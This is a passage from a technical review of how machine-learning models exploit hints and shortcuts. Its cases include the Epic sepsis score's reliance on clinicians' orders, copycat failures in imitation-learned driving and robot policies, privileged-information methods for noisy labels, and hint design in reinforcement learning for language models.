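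Brood, Dumeur and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models*. They trained a network on unlabeled satellite series, with environmental variables as either inputs or prediction targets, and froze it. They then trained a simple classifier on top to identify tree species or crop types in one European region and tested it in another, using no data from the second region to train or choose a model. Across 18 pairs of regions, auxiliary inputs tended to do best within a region and auxiliary outputs in a new one. This agrees with Xie and colleagues, but the pattern varied with the variable and the pair of regions.

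Extra inputs can also improve accuracy in new places. In *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization*, Rao and Rolf (2025) added map data or location features to images in four tasks. Performance improved in all four, and the gains were largest where labels were scarce or the test places were new. In one task, a network trained to map land cover in Pittsburgh was tested in Austin and Durham. Its extra inputs included a rough first guess at the answer, made by combining a coarse land cover map with street-map data. The researchers made this guess by the same method in all three cities, so it was probably about as reliable in the test cities as in training.

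Even location helped in one of Rao and Rolf's tests, which classified satellite images from areas outside those used in training. Adding it raised average precision from 51.1% to 55.6% with 2% of the training data, and from 69.5% to 70.3% with all of it. Rao and Rolf used an existing network to convert each latitude and longitude into 256 numbers carrying information about terrain and environment, rather than supplying raw coordinates. The test areas also came from a grid, so many of them probably lay between training areas, where interpolation works.

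### A sepsis score that includes doctors' suspicions

Hospital records contain a more direct kind of hint. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. A doctor who suspects it may order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, often before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders are strong evidence of sepsis, but a warning that relies on them comes after the doctor has begun to suspect it.

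Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a widely used sepsis score. The score's 50 variables include medication orders, Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. For the first version's training labels, the developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An antibiotic order would then match the label almost by definition.

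Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and updates every 20 minutes. They took the highest score in each hospitalization before a cutoff time and compared three cutoff times.

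Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The other columns use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged cases that were sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
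| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, so an alert at that stage carried almost no information. This cutoff matters for most cases, because a relevant order came before the criteria were met in 84.8% of them. AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before a blood culture order, but 0.61 using only scores from before an order for fluids.

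These results are consistent with the Epic score relying on clinicians' orders, but an earlier cutoff also leaves it less data of every kind. The median patient with sepsis had 79 orders on record when the criteria were met and 22 when the first order suggesting suspicion of sepsis came. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 is the effect of predicting earlier, then earlier prediction explains more than half of the Epic score's drop of 0.15, and reliance on orders explains at most about 0.06. This is a rough estimate, since the two models differ in other ways and nurses' assessments can also reflect suspicion.

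Using the highest score may also exaggerate the drop. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. If scores for patients without sepsis counted until discharge, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score. This would lower any model's AUROC as the cutoff moved earlier, and could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5.

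Epic replied that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that when emergency staff had access to the warnings, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who had usual care. These results can be compatible with those of Kamran and colleagues, because an alert may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects an infection, and Kamran and colleagues did not measure outcomes.

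### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses a different algorithm and trains on each hospital system's own records. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, it also follows the international consensus definition of sepsis.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 using predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. The new version beat the old one at all four systems, but most alerts were still false. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis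 when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, so its scores could not influence anyone's orders. Under the consensus definition, AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. They concluded that the new version did not have the old one's problem, but this result is weak evidence for that because they had already set the onset of sepsis at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the extra restriction removed very little. A third definition, which sets the onset by physical signs and organ failure, gives a better test, and AUROC fell slightly under the same restriction.

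Counting only scores from before the first lactate order had a much larger effect, lowering AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop suggests reliance on doctors' suspicion, but the restriction probably also left a sicker group, in which sepsis is harder to tell apart from other serious illness. The area under the precision-recall curve, which weighs false alarms more heavily, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as tends to happen when sepsis is more common among the patients tested.

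### Several changes at once

In the digit task, only the hint changed between training and testing, but Africa differs from the training data in vegetation, climate, the mix of land cover types and perhaps the relation between climate and land cover. The network without climate data lost 17.6 points there and the one with climate data lost 21.8, so most of the loss does not come from the extra input. The remaining 4.2 points could come from a changed relation between climate and land cover, from climate values outside the training range, or from the network learning less from the satellite series because climate data made the task easier. Separating these explanations would require changing the climate data while keeping the satellite series the same, just as the digit experiments changed the hints and kept the images the same.

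The two versions of the sepsis score differ in their algorithm, training records and definition of sepsis, and Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Kamran and colleagues, so we can't attribute the smaller drop before treatment to any one change. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the first version's likely problems, but Dutta and colleagues include medication administration among the second version's inputs. The hospitals also differ, and the second version did worse at the two systems made up only of large referral centers, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

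The label also depends on what doctors do. The consensus definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Cases that nobody suspected are not labeled as sepsis, so a model can score well by predicting which patients doctors will suspect. The alerts were also live at all four systems. An alert that prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could help a patient with failing organs meet the definition, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

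## Imitation learners that copy the previous action

A hint can also arise without anyone planting or supplying it, when a network learns to drive a car or move a robot by imitating an expert. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recordings of the expert. The real input is what the sensors recorded at some moment, and the label is what the expert did next. The trained network, or policy, then controls the car or robot on its own.

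One camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, or that a pedestrian has just walked behind a van, so designers often also give the policy the last few images or the car's own speed. These inputs also show what the expert was doing a moment earlier. Because experts change their actions only occasionally, the previous action is a hint with a very high q.

### A signal that rarely changes

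*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car waiting at a red light that turns green. Suppose the car chooses "brake" or "throttle" ten times a second, and the expert brakes for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds. The action changes once in these 600 decisions, so a policy that repeats the previous action gets 599 right, and q is about 0.998. The only conflict example is the decision where the expert responds to the green light.

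The failure then develops as follows:

1. During training, the previous action in the input is the expert's. Repeating it gives an error rate of 0.17%, and a test on other recordings of the same expert gives the same low figure.
2. Once the policy has learned to repeat, little gradient remains for learning about traffic lights. By the formula 2q(1 − q), it is about 1/150 of what it was at the start.
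3. On the road there is no expert, so the policy's own previous action takes the place of the expert's in the input.
4. While the car waits, that action is "brake", so the policy brakes, and the next input again contains "brake". The light turns green and the car stays where it is, wrong at all of the remaining 300 decisions.

The test on recordings misses this because the hint is always the expert's previous action, even after the policy makes a mistake. If the policy misses the green light, the expert in the recording still drives off, and from then on the previous action is "throttle". A policy that copies less strictly also does better on recordings than on the road. If it responds to a green light with 1% probability at each decision and otherwise repeats the previous action, it makes at most one mistake per green light on recordings, but on the road it waits 100 decisions on average,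 or ten seconds.

Actions in realistic driving data change slowly too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 100 hours of driving from CARLA, a widely used simulator. Steering and acceleration each ranged from −1 to 1. The squared difference between consecutive actions was below 0.001 at 68.8% of steps and at least 0.1 at only 9.0%.

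A policy can learn to copy its previous action without receiving that action as an input. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policy a single image and the car's speed, which it needs to decide whether to speed up or slow down. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped at the next step, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The resulting policies stopped too often and had difficulty restarting, which the researchers named the inertia problem. They also found that more demonstrations could make driving in new conditions worse, because most of the added data shows the same few simple behaviors.

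### More information and worse control

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that receives an image of the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If someone covers the dashboard, the policy has to learn from the road. Causal confusion is their term for this kind of mistake, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it.

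They tested this on two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In one condition, the input included the previous action as an extra number or a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the symbol was left out. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations. Every policy predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, including the previous action improved predictions on recordings but lowered the game score.

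The researchers had planted that hint, but they also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the hint came from the car's own past positions. Adding these positions improved perplexity on held-out recordings from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But in actual driving, the distance score fell from 269 to 145 and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though the collision counts varied widely.

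More history does not always hurt. Wen and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robots and hid the robots' velocities, so that a single observation lacked information the expert had used. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better. The last two training methods are among the fixes described below.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with dropout | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | DAgger | Expert |
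| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Adding a second observation raised the reward in five of the six tasks, because the velocity it revealed helped the policies more than copying hurt them. The evidence for copying is that most of these policies still did far worse than the expert and that their behavior was repetitive. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was smaller for the cloned policies than for the experts in all six tasks, by a factor of eight in Hopper. This measure is imperfect, since a robot that has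 fallen over or never started moving is also predictable, regardless of why it failed.

Chuang and colleagues tested for copying more directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. This changed 40.88% of the decisions to stopping. Since the current image was the same, the policy must have depended heavily on the past images.

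### Fixes

One approach is to find which inputs the policy should ignore. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it could act as a different policy for each subset. They then let it act and used each run's total reward to search for the best subset. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to identify the right inputs. The method requires each input to represent one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

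A simpler approach is to drop the past at random during training. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) removed the car's past positions from half of the training examples to make the network use other cues. In later experiments by de Haan and colleagues, this approach helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but on only one of the three Atari games. In the table above, dropout on the earlier observation lowered the reward in five of the six tasks. This is probably because dropout teaches a policy to act without the history but not to ignore it when it is present. Copying still fits the training examples that include the history, and the history is always present when the car is on the road.

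Wen and colleagues instead trained the policy against an adversary, as the neural stethoscope does in its adversarial mode, so that the previous action would be hard to recover from the policy's features. They also gave the adversary the next action, so that training would remove only what the previous action adds and not the information the two actions share, which the policy needs to predict the next action correctly. An information bottleneck also penalized the features for carrying more information than necessary.

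In Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck raised the policy's reward from 293 to 683, but it also made the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action on recordings about ten times as large. Choosing the policy with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lower reward.

The adversary did not work as well with camera images. Chuang and colleagues compared several methods in dense simulated traffic, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather.

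| Method | Successful runs out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Current and past images | 34.1 |
| Past images dropped at random | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 31.2 |
| More weight on moments when the action changes | 41.9 |
| DAgger | 42.7 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 |

DAgger is an older method that lets the policy act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the policy reached, and adds the answers to the training data. Giving more weight to moments when the action changes amounts to giving more weight to conflict examples. In the most successful method, one part of the network receives the past images and learns to predict only how much the action changes. Its features go to a second part, which also receives the current image and chooses the action. Copying the previous action is no longer a shortcut for the first part, because it would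 mean predicting no change even when the action changes. With this method, only 16.18% of decisions changed in the frozen-history test.

Other fixes target inertia. Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the image while still receiving the speed as an input. This encourages the network to learn visual cues such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the policy first predicts whether the car must stop or go. A policy can also avoid inertia by accelerating when it shouldn't, so researchers also need to count collisions. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports reductions of more than 75% in inertia and 30% in collisions in CARLA, using a policy that learns from inputs identified as causes.

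### A benchmark with new destinations

Most of these tests let the policy drive in situations much like those in the recordings, where the past is a good guide to what comes next. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) kept the past the same and changed the destination. They took 3,888 real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and generated other destinations for the car, such as one that required turning right instead of driving straight on. They ran the resulting 9,096 test cases in closed loop, meaning that each decision affected the situation the planner faced next.

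| Planner | Destinations | Reached | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation | Altered | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, taking the path that ends nearest the goal | Altered | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | Original | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
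| Imitation with reinforcement learning | Altered | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The drop from 51.0% to 20.6% is weak evidence of copying because the imitation planner doesn't receive the destination. It predicts six possible paths from the map and the past movements of the traffic, then follows the most likely one, so it will miss a new destination whether or not it copies. Zhou and colleagues call that comparison unfair and prefer the third row, in which the planner follows whichever of its paths ends nearest the destination. Adding reinforcement learning raised the figure from 30.8% to 49.6%, but this version received the destination, and it collided and left the road more often.

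### When the hint is part of the label

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which more data does not remove the shortcut. The method keeps a large pretrained robot model fixed. When the model is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and a small network, the residual head, learns a correction to add to the base model's action. The head keeps learning while the robot works, so the operator can see improvements within hours.

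Write a_b for the base action, a_h for the operator's action and Δ for the head's output. The label for the correction is a_h − a_b, so the head's error is

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h.

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy that outputs a_b + Δ and is trained to match the operator. If the head receives a_b as an input and can represent any function of its inputs, each head corresponds to exactly one cloned policy with the same training loss. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems are therefore equivalent for any training set and any loss that depends only on this error.

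Suppose the operator moves the gripper to 12 mm, where the socket is. If the base action was 10 mm, the label is +2, and if it was 7 mm, the label is +5. For a given socket position, the label falls by exactly one millimeter for every millimeter the base action rises. The head can reproduce this part of the label by copying the base action with the sign reversed. This cancels the base action, so the head has to learn the operator's whole action from the images instead of a small correction. In the driving example, the previous action is wrong when the light changes, but here −a_b is an exact part of the label in every example.

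The theorem doesn't imply that the resulting policy is bad, because learning the operator's whole action would work well with enough data and a large enough network. But the head is small and has only a few takeovers to learn from. The equivalence also doesn't hold exactly for the head that Guo and colleagues trained, because its loss penalizes large corrections.

Their remedy withholds the base action and gives the head only the length of the base model's intended step, along with the images and the robot's state. A large enough network could in principle still work out the base action from the images, the state and the instruction, so the remedy makes cancellation difficult for a small head but not impossible.

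They tested it on a real robot arm that had to insert three kinds of plug, with ten attempts each. The base model, π0.5, succeeded in 10.0% of attempts. After two hours of human takeovers, the corrected model succeeded in 53.3%. Retraining the base model with the same amount of human time raised its success rate to only 20.0%. To isolate the effect of the input, they ran a simulated task in which a robot attaches a soft thermal pad to a target area.

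| Setting | Success | Overlap with the target area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a head that doesn't receive the base action | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With a head that does receive it | 40.0% | 50.9% |

In many of the failed runs in the last row, the gripper hovered above the target and moved back and forth until time ran out. Judging by the percentages, each setting had about 40 runs, which is enough to show that withholding the base action works much better than supplying it. The evidence that supplying it is worse than having no correction at all is weaker, especially since the overlap improved.

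### Causal confusion or feedback

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe every relevant variable, so no hidden variable distorted the relation between the input and the expert's action. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain cloning would learn the correct response. They attribute the failures to covariate shift caused by feedback, in which a small mistake changes the policy's next input and leads it into situations that the expert rarely or never demonstrated.

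If a policy makes mistakes at a rate ε on the expert's recordings, its extra mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. If an expert helps in the situations the policy reaches, they need only grow in proportion to Tε. The stuck car in the traffic light example makes 300 mistakes. In that example, ε is 1/600 and T is 600, so Tε is 1 mistake and T²ε is 600, or one at every step.

How much harm copying does depends on the task. If the network can represent the expert's policy, enough data solves the problem. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy will reach, a simulator can help correct for the shift. If the policy reaches situations the expert never visits, it needs new answers from the expert. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most standard control benchmarks. In Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the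 expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results, and got reasonable performance with stronger optimization and different networks.

This argument applies to the traffic light when the light is visible. The right response to green is then to drive, whoever chose the previous action, and the policy fails because the recordings contain so few cars still braking at a green light. But suppose a truck hides the light from the camera while the expert knows that it is green. The expert's previous "throttle" is then evidence that the light is green, but the policy's own "throttle" is not. The correct probability of each action for the same input therefore differs between training and use, as it does when digit hints become random. Spencer and colleagues agree that such hidden information would cause failures even with unlimited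 data. Information can easily be hidden this way in CARLA, where the expert knows the full layout of the scene.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden information in a game with five levers, one of which is correct throughout a round. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The learner's first pull is a guess, and the feedback is negative. A cloned policy treats the pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds of that lever against any other by 36 (the factor q(K − 1)/(1 − q) for a hint with q = 0.9 and K = 5). The negative feedback only divides the odds by 4, so the policy becomes more confident in a lever it chose at random. A learner that treats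 the pull as its own uses only the feedback as evidence.

The researchers calculated both policies exactly, so a shortage of data did not affect the results. For some settings, the cloned policy kept pulling its first lever and was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls. The other policy matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. In simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, adding five steps of history made cloning worse but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance.

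The DAgger result shows that the history itself was not the problem, but it can't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict that training on the learner's own situations will help. The frozen-history test can't settle it either, because it shows that a policy relies on its past, which Spencer and colleagues accept.

A better experiment would collect matching histories, some produced by the expert and some by the policy, and ask the expert for the next action in each. If the answers are the same, the problem is covariate shift, and if they differ, the expert's past actions carried hidden information. Spencer and colleagues propose another option, which is to give more weight to the recorded situations that the policy reaches most often. This should fix pure covariate shift without new answers from the expert, as long as the recordings cover those situations, but not failures caused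 by hidden information. Their benchmarks could not test this because plain cloning already did too well on them.

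## Models trained with hints that are withheld at test time

The driving policies could always copy a previous action, even when it was no longer the expert's. Other models lose the hint entirely when training ends, and a model that has learned only to copy can then do no better than guess. But designers usually know in advance that the hint will be missing, so they can choose the hints and training method accordingly.

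### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Privileged information, such as facts about the person who labeled an image, can help a classifier cope with wrong labels. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested how much this help depends on the kind of information by keeping the images and labels the same and changing only the privileged information given to the network. In the four training sets below, between 16% and 60% of the labels were correct. Other networks labeled the images in ImageNet-PI, and people labeled those in the other three. At test time the researchers withheld the privileged information and scored the answers against the correct labels.

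The table shows accuracy for TRAM, the method from *Transfer and Marginalize*. Its network has a feature extractor, which turns the image into numbers, and two heads that predict the label from those numbers. One head also receives the privileged information, and only its errors update the feature extractor during training. The network uses the other head at test time.

| Training set | No privileged information | Real annotator information | The training label itself | The training label, only where it is wrong |
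| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0% | 64.9% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6% | 80.5% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

Supplying the training label as privileged information made the network perform worse than ordinary training did on all four datasets. This hint has q = 1 because it always matches the label the network has to fit. The head that received the label soon fitted every example by copying it, so hardly any gradient reached the feature extractor. The other head then had to classify images from barely trained features.

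Another method did even worse. It trains a single network on both the image and the privileged information, and at test time averages the network's predictions over about a thousand random values of that information. With the label as privileged information, accuracy was 29.5% on CIFAR-10H and 0.8% on ImageNet-PI. If a network only copies its hint, averaging over random hints gives the same answer for every image.

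The same shortcut helped when it worked only for the mislabeled images, because it kept their errors out of the feature extractor. Providing such a shortcut is impractical because it requires knowing which labels are wrong. A practical substitute is to add a random set of numbers, different for each image, to the real annotator information. The network can then use these numbers instead of the image to memorize individual mistakes. Adding them raised TRAM's accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N.

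Real annotator information helped on only two of the four datasets. It didn't help on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which provide it only as averages over batches of images. These averages carry little information about any particular label.

### Gains with other causes

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have credited privileged information with gains that came from something else. They first looked at distillation, in which a teacher network trains with the privileged information and a student network without access to it learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities. In one simulated task from the original work on this method, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary between two classes. With 200 training examples, the student scored 95%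 and an ordinary model 87%. With 2,000 examples, both scored 95%.

In another of the original experiments, the teacher received full images of handwritten digits and the student received the same images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The student did have an advantage after 50 epochs, when the original experiment stopped, but it disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

One experiment with TRAM replaced the privileged information with zeros. The task was to fit a curve when 30% of the labels were random, and the privileged information marked which ones. TRAM did as well with zeros as with the real information, so its two-headed design must have caused its faster learning on this task.

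They then tried both methods on four real datasets. The last column of the table shows results for a model that also gets the privileged information at test time.

| Task | No privileged information | TRAM | Distillation | Information kept at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will a shopper buy? | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
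| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The first two rows are AUROC, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 100, and the last two are accuracies in percent. For the shoppers, the privileged information was whether they clicked on an item or put it in their cart, which is strong evidence that they will buy it but isn't available when the prediction is made. The information was useful in all four tasks, but neither method measurably improved a model without it.

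The results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still stand despite this critique. TRAM has the same two heads in every column of their table, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10H ranged from 38% to 68%, so the content of the privileged information clearly mattered. The method had worked with information about who supplied the labels or which labels were likely to be wrong, and none of the four real datasets included information of this kind. The critique does undermine the idea that any extra feature will help as long as it predicts the label. Provodin and colleagues add that their results don't rule out a benefit in principle.

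### How much survives removal

A mathematical analysis separates how useful the information is from how much of that use survives when it is gone. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over predictors chosen before seeing any data. For a predictor h with training error r(h), they define

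Z = average over the prior of exp(−λ · r(h)),

where λ sets how heavily errors count. Z is large if many of the predictors fit the training data. Z* is the same quantity for predictors that also receive the privileged information. PAC-Bayesian theory uses such averages to derive upper bounds on test error, and the bound with privileged information is tighter exactly when the gap

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z

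is positive. But this is the bound for a predictor that keeps the information at test time. To deploy it, someone has to convert it into a predictor that does without. Let D be the increase in training error that this conversion causes, averaged over the predictors that training favors. The converted predictor has a tighter bound than one that never had the information whenever

ΔZ > λ · D.

The identity shortcut fails this condition, however useful the hint was in training. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the hint is always right, and the model learns to copy it. The training error is then 0 with the hint and 0.9 without it, so D = 0.9. If a predictor drawn from the prior is right a tenth of the time on average, log Z is at least −0.9λ. Since log Z* is at most 0, ΔZ can't exceed 0.9λ, which equals λD.

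Bokov and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts gains on test data. In one experiment, a model estimated a mixture of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was which cluster each point came from. They varied the overlap, averaging over 14 datasets at each setting, and found a correlation of 0.911 between the gap and the improvement on test data. In another experiment, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 examples, with a noisy measure of each example's distance from the boundary as privileged information. As they made this measure noisier, the gap and the gain in accuracy both shrank.

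These experiments are small, and they tested only half of the theory. In both, the predictors with and without the privileged information shared the same parameters, so the conversion was trivial and neither experiment tested a model that can't do without its hint. Both also used a loss with no upper limit, for which the bounds don't hold, so the gap served only as an indicator. In the cluster experiment, a point together with its cluster is never more probable than the point alone, so the gap is always zero or negative, whether or not the cluster labels help.

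### Why a hard question gives no signal

The studies of language models below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, and then has an advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

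If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 8, this is 0.8% for a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. A hint that raises p to 0.3 brings it to 94%.

However, the attempts in that group are answers to the question plus the hint, and training makes the good ones more likely when the hint is present. The update itself does not ensure that they become more likely without the hint.

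### From an abstract cue to the full answer

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) present a method called NuRL and compare four kinds of hint, each revealing more than the last. In one of their questions, players on three football teams receive balls in various colors, and the task is to find what percentage of all the balls are yellow (14.35%).

| Kind of hint | What it contains for this question | Resulting accuracy without hints |
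| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract cue | Count the yellow balls, divide by the total across all teams, multiply by 100 | Highest |
| Partial steps | The first quarter of a solution, including 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls | Slightly lower |
| Explanation | A complete solution ending in 14.35% | Lower still |
| Answer | "14.35%", with a request to treat it only as a reference | Lowest |

When the prompt contained the answer, the model learned to output it without real reasoning, even when asked not to accept it blindly. This is the identity shortcut again. In NuRL, one attempt in each group of eight gets no hint. If the seven attempts with the answer copy it and the eighth fails, each copy has a positive advantage, so training reinforces copying.

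The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much a hint reveals, because the explanations replaced failed attempts while the other hints were added to the question. But the ranking agrees with Lamy-Poirier and Xu's finding that camera-position hints do harm when they are too close to the truth.

Chen and colleagues used abstract cues in their main experiments. The model wrote these cues itself before training. It first explained why the known answer was right, then condensed the explanation into the idea needed to solve the problem. In a second version, the stronger model o4-mini wrote the cues. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with no hints at test time.

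| Model | GRPO without hints | Cues from the model itself | Cues from o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| OctoThinker, 3B | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |

The gains are modest but consistent. The cues from o4-mini helped more on average here, but they did not improve the Llama model's score on a set of harder mathematics contests (4.0% with or without them).

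Keeping the answer out of hints has become something of a design rule. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* replaces partial answers with abstract "meta-hints". It also introduces affinity, a measure of how compatible outside guidance is with what the model would do by itself.

### When to give the hint

Good hints can do harm if the model gets them too often. Chen and colleagues varied when the Llama model got hints (from the start or only after ordinary training had stopped improving) and on which questions (all of them or only those where every attempt had failed).

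| Hints available | Questions that get one | MATH 500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | None | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| From the start | All | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| From the start | Only those with no success | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| After ordinary training levels off | All | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| After ordinary training levels off | Only those with no success | 58.0% | 28.3% |

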